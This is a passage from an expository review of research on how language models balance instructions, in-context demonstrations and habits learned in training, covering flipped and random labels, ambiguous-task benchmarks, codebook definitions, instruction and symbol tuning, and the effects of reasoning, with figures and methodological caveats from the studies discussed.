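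They then estimated how much of the gain comes from learning the format. Before instruction tuning, only 27% of the model's answers to classification tasks were among the allowed labels, and 13% were correct. After training on one example per task, 97% were allowed labels and 43% were correct, but a program that picked allowed labels at random scored 42.6%. With 200 examples per task, the model reached 52%. So about 30 of the 39 points gained could come from answering in the right format and guessing. This is an upper limit, because a model can match a guesser's average score without guessing.

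In Kung and Peng's other results, the content of the prompt mattered more. Training with incorrect demonstrations did little harm with at most 50 training examples per task, but an incorrect demonstration in the test prompt lowered every model's score. Most of the tasks with large losses were analogies, where the demonstration has to show which relationship to apply. They also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on responses written by an OpenAI model. Cutting the definitions lowered its score by 3 points in classification and by almost 10 points in tasks that required free text. They did not test larger models or models trained with human feedback.

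### The random-label test repeated

A year after Min and colleagues, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) repeated the random-label test with more sensitive measurements in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine classification tasks, varying the number of demonstrations from zero to as many as the prompt could hold. They needed only a single pass through a prompt to get results for every number of demonstrations, because a model computes a probability for every token, including each demonstration's label, from the tokens before it. For example, the probability of the tenth label is a prediction after nine demonstrations.

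They measured log likelihood as well as accuracy. Log likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Suppose that random labels lower this probability from 95% to 60% on every item of a two-label task. Accuracy stays at 100%, but the log likelihood drops by ln(0.95/0.60), or about 0.46. A model that uses the labels should show this kind of drop, since random labels are evidence that the input does not predict the answer.

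When a model given correct labels did better than guessing, switching to random labels almost always lowered its log likelihood significantly. The largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks, with drops ranging from 0.04 in recognizing paraphrases to 0.80 in sorting news by topic. On film reviews the drop was 0.51, about the same as in the example above. Some of the smaller models did better with randomly labeled demonstrations than with none, as Min and colleagues would predict, but they improved more with correct labels.

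Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect:

- Min and colleagues measured only whether answers were right, which can hide large changes in confidence.
- They used 16 demonstrations, and the harm from random labels grows as the prompt gets longer.
- Only one of their models, GPT-3, had more than 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more strongly.
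- Some of their models may have been close to guessing on some tasks, where random labels can do little further damage.

The second reason needs some qualification. Min and colleagues did vary the number of demonstrations in a side experiment and mostly found losses of 0.8 to 1.6 points. But they tested only MetaICL and GPT-J, so the result is weak evidence about large models. Their paper supports the last reason, reporting in a footnote that three of their models, used with the direct method, were not significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets.

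In a second experiment, Kossen and colleagues tested whether models can learn a relationship that could not have been in their training data. They asked the models to identify who had written each message in a private conversation between two of the paper's authors. All the models except the smaller instruction-tuned Falcon did better than guessing, and the Llama 2 models improved with more demonstrations. The models also partly followed flipped labels, though with less confidence than correct ones.

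Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, draw a distinction that fits both sets of results. A model may use demonstrations to recognize a task it already knows, which random labels are enough for, or to learn a new relationship between inputs and labels. In their tests on GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, performance from recognition alone did not improve with larger models or more demonstrations, while learning improved with both. Random labels would therefore seem to do little harm to performance in small models given few demonstrations, but more in large models given many.

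### Success on a familiar task

On a familiar task, a model can succeed while ignoring both the instruction and the demonstrations, so success alone does not show which, if either, it used. Farajidizaji and Raina gave small models reading-comprehension questions with four options. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the correct option 81.1% of the time when the instruction asked for it, and 80.6% when the instruction asked for an incorrect one. In an ordinary test, which asks only for correct answers, the first figure would look like evidence that the model followed the instruction.

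Familiarity may also explain why written definitions help more in some fields than in others. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) altered or swapped label definitions and found that models often relied on what they had learned in training instead, particularly on general tasks. Explicit definitions helped more on specialized tasks.

Social scientists who use language models to sort texts into categories need to know whether a model applies the definitions in their codebook or relies on each label's usual meaning. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026), Mishra, Gupta and colleagues moved each definition in three political codebooks to a different label, so that the definition of a march might appear under "rally". Mistral-7B followed the rearranged definitions on 11% of news reports about American protests and gave the original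 label on 56%. For sentences from party manifestos, the figures were 3% and 30%. On the protest reports, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B also gave the original label more than twice as often as the new one.

This is a harsh test of whether models use definitions, because the labels keep their ordinary names. A human assistant who found "rally" defined as a march might well assume a mistake. The test also does not show how models respond to a more typical change, such as a narrower definition of a protest. But further training on correctly labelled texts made the models more accurate and more likely to keep the original labels without reliably increasing their use of the definitions, so accuracy would have been a misleading guide to whether they were applying the codebook.

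Demonstrations had much more influence, though part of their benefit required little understanding of the task. Mishra and colleagues added the labelled texts most similar to the new one to the prompt, which greatly improved accuracy on two of the three datasets. Choosing the most common label among those texts, without using a language model to make the choice, achieved 74% to 93% of Mistral's improvement. Demonstrations could also get Mistral to follow the rearranged codebook. When every definition was under a new label but the demonstrations kept the old ones, Mistral's score for following the new codebook was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers relabelled the demonstrations to match the definitions, the score rose to between 0.49 and 0.70.

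## Can an instruction settle what the demonstrations leave open?

An instruction can settle what the demonstrations leave open, but in 2022 only the largest instruction-tuned models reliably used instructions this way, and even they often kept to a strong habit. Testing this requires a task that a model cannot solve by habit alone. Webson and Pavlick tried misleading instructions on a familiar task, which a model could solve by habit.

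### Two features and two demonstrations

Tamkin and colleagues built such tasks for a benchmark called AmbiBench. This prompt follows their templates:

```
Output 'X' if the sentence contains an outdoor location and 'Y' otherwise.

The duck is in the marsh.
>X

The critic is in the theatre.
>Y

The hiker is in the meadow.
>
```

The duck, an animal outdoors, is labeled X, and the critic, a person indoors, is labeled Y. These labels fit both "X means an animal" and "X means an outdoor location". The hiker is a person outdoors, so the correct label is Y under the first rule and X under the second. Only the instruction shows which rule is right, and the redacted version of the prompt omits that information.

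AmbiBench has six tasks in three pairs. Of the other two pairs, one combines a religious or secular leader with "he" or "she", and the other combines a proper or common noun with a negated or affirmative verb. The choice of feature, the order of the examples and the meaning of the letters are random, so a model that always favoured one letter or one feature would be right about half the time.

Each model answered 720 prompts with the informative instruction and 720 with the redacted one. Tamkin and colleagues also recruited 84 people online and gave each of them a single prompt. With the informative instruction, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. Two large OpenAI models trained on human feedback data, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. All the other models did much worse, including the 175-billion-parameter base version of GPT-3 and an even larger base model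 called Jurassic-1 Jumbo, so size alone was not enough. Human feedback training alone was not enough either, because smaller models that had it also did much worse.

With the redacted instruction, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as expected, except on negation, where people were right every time without being told the rule. People evidently have biases of their own, and a "not" stands out to them. The human scores are rough, because only 33 people saw the informative instruction and 51 the redacted one, fewer than ten per task for each instruction.

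The same ambiguity can arise in ordinary use. Tamkin and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 to write commands for creating storage on Amazon's cloud service. Both demonstrations used Japanese names and put the storage in Japan. For people with other names, the model sometimes chose another region, and did so far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding a demonstration with a name of the same origin as those being tested nearly eliminated the problem. They did not test whether an instruction to use the same region for everyone would also work.

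### Learning the rule from more demonstrations

In a second experiment, the category stayed hidden and the number of demonstrations rose to 20. The two features now varied independently, so each demonstration after the first halved the chance that both rules still fitted.

Tamkin and colleagues compared the results with an ideal Bayesian learner, which guesses until the demonstrations rule out one feature and makes no mistakes after that. This slightly understates the best possible accuracy, because even when both rules fit the demonstrations, they agree on half of all new sentences, and a learner could get those right without knowing which rule is correct.

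The 96 human participants each worked through 20 sentences and saw the correct answer after each one. Text-davinci-002 clearly outperformed them, though it fell well short of the ideal learner. The participants did about as well as Jurassic-1 Jumbo and a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. So people were at least as good as the best models at using an instruction, but worse at learning from demonstrations. Tamkin and colleagues caution against calling text-davinci-002 superhuman, since some participants may have become tired or distracted.

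Larger models were not consistently more accurate. The 6.7-billion-parameter base model beat the 175-billion-parameter one, and training with human feedback lowered the smaller model's accuracy but greatly raised the larger model's.

A model that had learned a rule from demonstrations often could not state it. Tamkin and colleagues gave the two best models 20 demonstrations and then asked them what the withheld category was. The models sometimes named the category correctly when it was religious leaders or proper nouns, but they struggled with the other four tasks. This evidence is preliminary because each model gave only 10 or 20 answers per task.

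### An instruction or clearer demonstrations?

Adding an instruction and choosing clearer demonstrations are two remedies for an ambiguous prompt. Si and colleagues compared them directly, which AmbiBench does not do. They tested base GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 on real reviews, online comments, sentence pairs and yes-or-no questions, starting from 16 demonstrations that fitted two rules equally well.

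One of the two was always the dataset's usual rule, such as sentiment for reviews or toxicity for comments. The other was an alternative, such as the topic, the length or the presence of words in capitals. Si and colleagues tried to steer the models in both directions, because a user might want either rule. They tested four changes to the prompt:

- an instruction that described the intended rule
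- label words that hinted at it, such as "short" and "long" instead of 1 and 0
- a one-line explanation after each demonstration
- clear demonstrations, which replaced half of the 16 with examples where the two rules disagreed and the label followed the intended one

The first row of the table gives the percentage of test items that the models labelled by the intended rule without any of these changes. The other rows give the change in percentage points.

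| Change to the prompt | Base model, usual rule | Instruction-tuned model, usual rule | Base model, alternative rule | Instruction-tuned model, alternative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Clear demonstrations | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

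The instruction barely helped the base model, and in one case it had the opposite effect. When the model was instructed to sort reviews by whether they were about films or restaurants, the share it sorted that way fell from 44% to 22%. For the instruction-tuned model, the instruction worked better than clear demonstrations in both directions, by about three points. That lead is an average over very different features, so it is much less striking than the contrast between the two models.

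The two directions also cover different tasks. Si and colleagues left reviews out of the figures for the usual rule because both models already labelled them almost entirely by sentiment. The figures for the alternative rule include reviews, where the models' habits were strongest.

Clear demonstrations helped the base model less than the gains suggest. When the intended rule was the usual one, they raised its score from 39.5% to 52.4%, which is about chance. The model no longer favoured the wrong rule, but it had hardly adopted the right one. The prompts contained eight clear demonstrations, though an ideal learner that trusted the labels would need only one.

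### Why strong habits resisted

The results for reviews show how much the outcome depended on the alternative rule. These are the percentages of reviews that the instruction-tuned model labelled by each alternative rather than by sentiment:

| Alternative rule | No change | Instruction | Clear demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 8 | 99 | 99 |
| Words in capitals | 2 | 38 | 44 |
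| Presence of "food" or "nice" | 2 | 31 | 34 |
| Length | 1 | 19 | 24 |
| Final punctuation mark | 1 | about 15 | 2 |

A model might stick to sentiment because its preference is strong or because it finds the alternative hard to apply. The results for online comments help separate these explanations, since the model had no clear preference there between toxicity and the alternatives. When told to judge whether a comment had more than 40 words, it did so 80% of the time. It followed the same rule only 19% of the time on reviews, so it could apply the rule fairly well when no strong preference competed, though comments and reviews may differ in other ways that matter. When the instruction was about words in capitals, the model followed it only 56% of the time even on comments, which suggests that difficulty was a large part of the problem.

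Either remedy could also override a habit almost completely, raising the share of reviews the model sorted by topic from 8% to 99%. Topic, like sentiment, is part of a review's meaning, and Si and colleagues found that features unrelated to meaning were generally the hardest to steer towards.

The better remedy also depended on the rule. On sentence pairs, the instruction raised the use of a rule about negation words from 35% to 63%, while clear demonstrations left it at 35%. For a rule about whether the two sentences shared the same words, the instruction lowered use from 39% to 35%, while clear demonstrations raised it to 52%.

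Some of the best results came from naming a feature within the demonstrations, through labels or explanations. When reviews were labeled "short" or "long", the instruction-tuned model used length 72% of the time. Explanations that named the final punctuation mark raised use of the punctuation rule to about 50%, far more than an instruction or clear demonstrations did.

### Training on ambiguous demonstrations

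When changing the prompt is not enough, developers can fine-tune the model. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned the largest base GPT-3 on just 272 ambiguous prompts from four AmbiBench tasks and tested it on the other two. They did this three times, so that each pair of tasks served once as the test. The fine-tuned models matched text-davinci-002 and appeared to do better over the first eight demonstrations.

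In a control experiment, the model was trained on prompts with the same kind of sentences, but only one feature varied. Some sentences might mention people and others animals, for example, but all would be set indoors. This training brought no improvement, so the earlier gain seems to have come from practice at working out which of two features mattered. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002 may have had similar practice, since some of the prompts in OpenAI's human feedback data contained several examples. OpenAI did not release the data, so they could not check this.

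The new tasks had the same structure as the training tasks, with two candidate features in a short sentence, so the experiment doesn't show how far the skill extends. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports a similar limit. A model trained on a single task could not handle new tasks with misleading features. A model trained on many such tasks could, as long as the new data came from a similar process.

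In *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2024) trained three instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, to use the instruction instead. Each training prompt included an instruction to focus on or ignore a particular feature, and the correct answer changed accordingly. On questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, the models learned to use or ignore six features, such as gender or race, and did about as well on three features absent from training.

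Without this training, the same models changed their answers much less, even with the instruction and four examples in the prompt. This prompt was a weak alternative to training because Lamb and colleagues drew the examples at random. In one test, the model had to label sentence pairs by genre, and four random examples would often omit one of the three genres. The trained models had a related problem with genres they had not seen in training, because an instruction to go by genre did not specify which label a new genre should get.

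### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Tamkin and colleagues' or Si and colleagues' comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. *CLAMBER* (2024) reuses three of the AmbiBench tasks, but uses them to test whether models can recognize an ambiguous request and ask about it.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) includes a small test of ambiguous demonstrations without an instruction. Pairs such as [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4 fit both "choose the even number" and "choose the first number". With only such pairs in the prompt, the model never chose the even number when the two rules disagreed. When the demonstrations included pairs such as [3, 4] → 4, which fit the even-number rule but not the first-number rule, it chose the even number 94% of the time.

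Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) ran the closest test of instructions on current models in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* They asked models to predict whether a company would file a message in folder A or B. Each message had or lacked each of six properties, such as a request for payment or a mention of travel. The rule specified whether each of two properties had to be present or absent, and a message went into folder A only if it met both requirements. There are 15 pairs of properties and four combinations for each pair, so 60 rules are possible.

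The prompt described all 60 rules as equally likely and sometimes added a note. A broad note named one of the two properties, which left 20 rules. A specific note named both and stated whether one of them had to be present, which left two. Nguyen and colleagues calculated how many extra demonstrations would have reduced a model's error as much as the note did. The table compares an ideal Bayesian learner with Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, both set to reason before answering.

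| Note | Demonstrations in the prompt | Ideal learner | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 or less |
| Broad | 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Specific | 0 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Specific | 2 | 11.4 | 9.9 | 9.5 |

On its own, the broad note doesn't help predict which folder a message goes to. A quarter of the 60 rules send any given message to folder A, and so do a quarter of the 20 that the note leaves. The note becomes useful only when demonstrations can eliminate some of those 20. Demonstrations also make the specific note more useful, because they can settle the one choice it leaves open. Instructions and demonstrations can therefore help more together than their separate effects would suggest.

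Reasoning made a large difference. With the specific note and two demonstrations, GPT-6 Sol without reasoning had an average squared error of 0.130, compared with 0.027 for the ideal learner. Giving every message a 25% chance of going into folder A would have an error of about 0.19. The models in the 2022 and 2023 experiments also mostly had to answer without reasoning first, which may have caused some of their failures.

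This task gave the models no strong habit to overcome, since the prompt listed the possible rules and made them equally likely. No one has tested whether a current model would still label reviews by sentiment when both the instruction and the demonstrations indicate labeling by punctuation.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect of reasoning when models had to estimate an average from a few noisy numbers and a sentence about where it probably lay. The most precise sentence helped the ideal learner about as much as 35 extra numbers. None of the five models tested got a third of that benefit without reasoning, but with reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B got essentially all of it. The wording still mattered, though. When the sentence gave the average as "about" some value, "give or take" another, Haiku 5.5 just repeated the first value in 71% of the replies in which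 it had reasoned.

In another test, they warned the models that the specific note had a 50% chance of being irrelevant, so the demonstrations could now provide evidence about the note as well as the rule. An ideal learner would trust the note more or less depending on how well it fitted the demonstrations. A simpler method would give it half the weight regardless, unless the demonstrations ruled it out. Where the two methods gave clearly different predictions, Haiku 5.5 was closer to the ideal learner 90% of the time with two demonstrations and 99% with four. For GPT-6 Sol, the figures were 77% and 87% with reasoning, and 45% in both cases without it.

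## How do size and instruction tuning change a model's readiness to depart from habit?

In Si and colleagues' tests, models often kept sorting film reviews by sentiment despite both an instruction and clear demonstrations to do otherwise. How readily a model departs from habit depends on the model as well as the task. To study this, researchers give models either an instruction or demonstrations that call for an unusual answer, then count how often the models still give the usual one. Nearly all these experiments test only one of the two against habit, so they don't show which a model would follow if the instruction and demonstrations disagreed.

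Larger models generally depart from habit more readily in both kinds of experiment. Instruction tuning helps models learn what an unfamiliar label means, but it often makes them less likely to follow demonstrations that contradict a label's usual meaning.

### Demonstrations with flipped labels

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* tests demonstrations against habit on six tasks with two labels each, such as judging sentiment. Jerry Wei and colleagues put 16 demonstrations of each label in the prompt, with no instruction. They flipped a growing share of the labels in the demonstrations, from none to half (equivalent to random labels) to all. They scored the answers against the true labels, so low accuracy means the model followed the flipped ones.

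OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was 90.3% accurate when the examples in its prompt had correct labels and 22.5% accurate when the labels were flipped. Reversing every answer would have given an accuracy of 9.7%, so the model's accuracy fell about 84% of the way to a full reversal. The accuracy of small models barely changed and mostly stayed above 50%. GPT-3 could stop favoring the true labels, but it did not adopt the flipped ones. Even the version with 175 billion parameters did no worse than guessing.

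Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that only large models can override what they learned in training. But they count the largest GPT-3 as a small model because it behaved like one, which makes the conclusion partly circular. OpenAI also never published the size of text-davinci-002. Google's PaLM allows a cleaner comparison, since its three base versions, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, had the same training data. They showed a similar trend with size, and none had an accuracy below 31%.

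Newer small models depart from habit more easily than these results suggest. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using at most eight demonstrations. The prompts also contained an ordinary instruction, such as to classify a review's sentiment, which favored the habitual labels. Even so, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter base Llama 3.1 on sentences from film reviews fell from 91.9% with correct labels to 37.4% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, its accuracy was still dropping steeply as the number of demonstrations increased, from 66.4% with four to 37.4% with eight.

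Krishna Kumar nevertheless concludes that models of this size cannot override the usual meaning of labels, because their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. This measure counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model, however well it followed the demonstrations.

The accuracies do not rise or fall steadily with model size. On the same film-review sentences, the versions of Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters scored 66.9%, 81.6% and 63.0% with eight flipped demonstrations. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with about 1.3 billion parameters improved at flipped-label tasks as demonstrations were added. This improvement is weaker evidence of a reversal, because a model that starts by giving the usual labels scores very low on such a test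 and can improve a lot without reaching 50%.

A model's readiness to depart from habit also depends on the task. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more demonstrations to adopt flipped labels for financial news than to take on a persona.

### Why instruction tuning can help and hurt

Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, never fell below chance in Jerry Wei and colleagues' experiment, even when every label was flipped. But in a second experiment, with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM of the same size by 9.6 percentage points and almost matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM.

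The difference probably comes from what the training rewarded. Some of Flan-PaLM's training prompts contained demonstrations, so the model practiced using them. But the labels were ordinary words, so relying on their meanings also led to correct answers. When the labels are "foo" and "bar", only the practice with demonstrations helps. When the labels are flipped, the demonstrations conflict with the words' meanings. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthened the use of both demonstrations and meanings, but the use of meanings more. They could not tell whether the tuning strengthened the model's associations or made the model rely more on those it already had.

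Instruction tuning can make a model learn more from each demonstration and still need more demonstrations to override a label's usual meaning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that "positive" has its usual meaning, and that each flipped demonstration halves those odds. Ten demonstrations bring them to about even. If tuning raises the starting odds to 1,000,000 to 1 but each demonstration now divides them by three, the tuned model needs about 13. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the odds are even from the start, so the tuned model simply learns faster.

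Instruction tuning does not always prevent a reversal. Text-davinci-002, which came closest to a full reversal, is instruction-tuned. Jerry Wei and colleagues could not establish that it had the same base model as GPT-3, so they did not compare the two to measure the effect of tuning.

Krishna Kumar's results include both versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The table shows their percentage accuracy against the true labels on the five two-label tasks. Every prompt had eight demonstrations.

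| Task | Base, correct labels | Base, flipped labels | Tuned, correct labels | Tuned, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 91.9 | 37.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| Sentiment of full film reviews | 92.2 | 41.1 | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| Hate speech | 75.2 | 34.6 | 66.8 | 53.7 |
| Questions with the same meaning | 77.3 | 60.1 | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| Sentences with the same meaning | 71.1 | 54.4 | 64.6 | 44.7 |

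The base version followed the flipped labels more often on four of the five tasks. This agrees with the PaLM results, but the difference on film reviews is modest, and the tuned version fell slightly below 50%.

Flipped labels are an artificial case, since few users want "negative" to mean "positive". In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic case, in which a model can learn a particular person's views, or some other pattern, only from the examples. For instance, the model might be given one person's answers to several survey questions and have to predict that person's next answer. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. On these tasks, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On eight ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, also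 given with examples, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

The loss of accuracy was often small, but the tuned models became much too confident. On questions from the World Values Survey, tuning lowered the accuracy of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the person's real answer fell from about 22% to less than 2%. Sorensen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that tuning may create strong preferences that examples can't easily shift, or that it may focus too heavily on tasks with a single right answer.

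### Training with arbitrary labels

If ordinary labels teach a model to rely on their meanings, training with arbitrary labels might reverse the effect. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested this on Flan-PaLM in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They took 22 classification datasets, removed the instructions and replaced the labels with symbols from a set of about 30,000 numbers, strings of letters and unrelated words. Each training prompt had between 2 and 10 demonstrations per label. The model could find the right answer only by working out from these demonstrations what the labels stood for.

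They then tested the models on new datasets with flipped labels. This time they scored the answers against the flipped labels, so a high score means the model followed the demonstrations. Before symbol tuning, Flan-PaLM scored far below chance. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion and 34.0 for the 540-billion, although none of the training prompts had flipped labels.

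Even after these gains, the average was only about 50%. The models clearly followed the flipped labels on some datasets, such as one that separates subjective from objective sentences, but still leaned towards the true labels on others. Symbol tuning brought Flan-PaLM back to roughly the level of the original PaLM, or somewhat above it. PaLM did worse here than in the earlier experiment, perhaps because these prompts had only 4 demonstrations per label instead of 16, or because the datasets differed.

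Symbol tuning also lowered the smallest model's accuracy on ordinary prompts with instructions and meaningful labels, from 63.9% to 57.6%, while the larger models improved slightly. Wei, Hou and colleagues tried mixing in ordinary instruction-tuning data to prevent this kind of loss. A small share of symbol-tuning data was enough to improve performance with meaningless labels, but the models followed flipped labels more often as that share increased, so adding ordinary data sacrifices some of their ability to override habits.

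Sorensen and colleagues tried a similar remedy for their survey tasks. They trained base models on descriptions followed by many examples from the same source, such as one person's answers. On new tasks, these models mostly matched the base models' accuracy and gave more probability to the real answers to multiple-choice questions. In both experiments, further training avoided or repaired the damage when the examples in the training prompts contained information the model needed.

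### Does the habit disappear?

A model may give the flipped label most of the time but with low confidence. Kossen and colleagues measured this uncertainty as entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p* over the label probabilities. With two labels, entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability and about 0.69 when both are equally likely.

With the longest prompts, the models did better than guessing on flipped labels but were still less certain than with ordinary ones. On film reviews, the average difference in entropy was 0.52 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 0.17 for the 70-billion-parameter one. If a model always gives the ordinary label a probability of 99%, a difference of 0.17 corresponds to a probability of about 94% for the flipped label, and 0.52 to about 74%. On news topics, however, the larger model had the larger difference, 1.00 compared with 0.75.

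This uncertainty levelled off as demonstrations were added, so Kossen and colleagues doubt that longer prompts would remove it. An ideal learner would grow more certain with each example that confirmed the flipped labels. With "A" and "B" as labels, the models learned more slowly than with ordinary labels but faster than with flipped ones, and they learned equally well whichever letter stood for "positive". The difficulty with flipped labels therefore seems to come from what the labels already mean.

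Kossen and colleagues reject both of Jerry Wei and colleagues' main claims, that large models can override prior knowledge and that small models do not change their predictions. Their objection to the claim about small models is well supported, because even the 7-billion-parameter models shifted towards the flipped labels. Their objection to the claim about large models depends on what counts as overriding. Text-davinci-002 gave the flipped answer in more than three quarters of cases, which is enough for many practical purposes, but habit could still have lowered its confidence in those answers. Jerry Wei and colleagues did not measure confidence, and Kossen and colleagues did not test text-davinci-002 or PaLM.

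The order of the demonstrations also affects how far a model departs from habit. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of correct and flipped examples, with the correct ones first, the flipped ones first, or the two alternating. The models tended to favour whichever kind came last, so flipped examples lose some of their influence if correct ones follow them.

They also tried adding an instruction to flip the labels, so that both the instruction and the demonstrations opposed the habit. One version said that "negative" meant "positive" and vice versa, another told the model to flip the meaning of all answers, and a third told it to ignore all prior knowledge. The first two helped most, but only when there were few demonstrations. Adding more sometimes lowered accuracy, as if the instruction were losing its effect. With many demonstrations, none of the instructions made any difference,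 and accuracy again levelled off below the level reached with ordinary labels.

The instruction's benefit might fade because the demonstrations have already conveyed what it states, but that would not explain why the instruction and demonstrations together still fell short of normal performance. These results come from the most favourable cases, a 65-billion-parameter Llama and a 40-billion-parameter Falcon on film reviews. The instructions had surprisingly little effect on the largest Llama 2. None of the models in the study was trained with human feedback. Kossen and colleagues expected that more capable models might flip all their answers from an instruction alone.

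### Instructions that contradict habit

Farajidizaji and Raina asked Qwen3.5 models to give the opposite sentiment of film reviews, an incorrect option in multiple-choice questions, and twice the correct answer to arithmetic problems. They averaged the results over three wordings of each instruction.

Simply counting how often a model gives the usual answer would confuse obedience with inability, because a model that can't solve a problem will rarely give the usual answer to it. Their failure rate therefore covers only questions that the model answers correctly under an ordinary instruction. It is the share of those questions for which the model still gives the correct answer when the instruction asks for something else:

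failure rate = P(correct answer under the unusual instruction | correct answer under the ordinary instruction)

The table shows the failure rate, in percent, on one dataset for each kind of task. RACE-M contains reading-comprehension questions with four options, and MultiArith contains arithmetic word problems.

| Parameters | Reading comprehension (RACE-M) | Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
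|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.72 | 93.57 | 60.69 |
| 2 billion | 97.97 | 84.14 | 21.51 |
| 4 billion | 80.74 | 36.83 | 19.91 |
| 9 billion | 25.09 | 49.92 | 5.19 |
| 27 billion | 4.15 | 8.63 | 17.73 |

On reading comprehension, the failure rate fell from 95.72% for the smallest model to 4.15% for the largest. The larger models were also better at the ordinary task, so they hadn't simply become worse at finding the correct option. The reading comprehension and sentiment columns are not directly comparable, because a model that answered at random would have a failure rate of about 25% with four options and 50% with two sentiment labels.

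On MultiArith, the failure rate rose from 5.19% for the 9-billion-parameter model to 17.73% for the 27-billion one, the two largest tested, even though accuracy under the ordinary instruction rose from 78% to 97%. The dataset has 180 problems, so the larger model gave the undoubled answer to about 31 of the 175 it could solve, and the smaller one to about 7 of 141. Farajidizaji and Raina interpret this as a return to the familiar task. The additional problems the larger model solved may also have been harder, which left it less able to do the extra multiplication. The prompts asked for only the final answer, and the experimenters had switched off the models' reasoning mode.

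The arithmetic results also need careful interpretation because the failure rate counts only cases where the model gives the usual answer. If the usual answer is 12 and the instruction requires 24, a model that answers 20 has not followed the instruction, but this does not count as a failure. The smallest model's figure on MultiArith is particularly uncertain because it could solve only about 16 of the problems.

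Wording affected mid-sized models the most. On film reviews, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across the three wordings.

### Reasoning before an unusual answer

Reasoning might help a model notice that the usual answer is not what the user wants. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,012 requests, half in Chinese and half in English, that go against common patterns in training data. Some ask for deliberate spelling mistakes or for advice in a single unbroken block of text. Others give the model ten easy questions and tell it to get exactly five right. Language models graded the answers and agreed with human experts 98% of the time.

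The table compares two sizes of Qwen3 on the English requests, each in a version that reasons before answering and one that does not. "Flawed questions" contain a hidden error that the model should point out, such as multiple-choice options that are all wrong.

| Model | All requests | Deliberately wrong answers | Flawed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters, no reasoning | 30.4 | 14.3 | 27.0 |
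| 30 billion parameters, reasoning | 49.2 | 57.4 | 11.1 |
| 235 billion parameters, no reasoning | 40.3 | 21.9 | 34.8 |
| 235 billion parameters, reasoning | 54.2 | 58.4 | 5.9 |

The larger model did better overall in both versions, but reasoning made a bigger difference than size. The smaller model with reasoning outscored the larger one without it. The gain from reasoning was especially large for deliberately wrong answers, where the model has to work out the correct answer and then avoid giving it.

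Reasoning lowered the scores on flawed questions. These requests contain no instruction to depart from habit, so the model has to detect the flaw unprompted. Reasoning seems to have helped when the prompt stated the unusual requirement, but not when the model had to infer it. All these models date from 2025, when the best score on the English requests was 75.7%, from OpenAI's o3.

### Training that strengthens a habit

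Larger models obey unusual instructions more often in these tests, but training can undo this ability. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied how instructions lost their effect on a habit they had deliberately trained. Their questions about everyday decisions each had two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model to prefer one side, then instructed them to answer according to the other.

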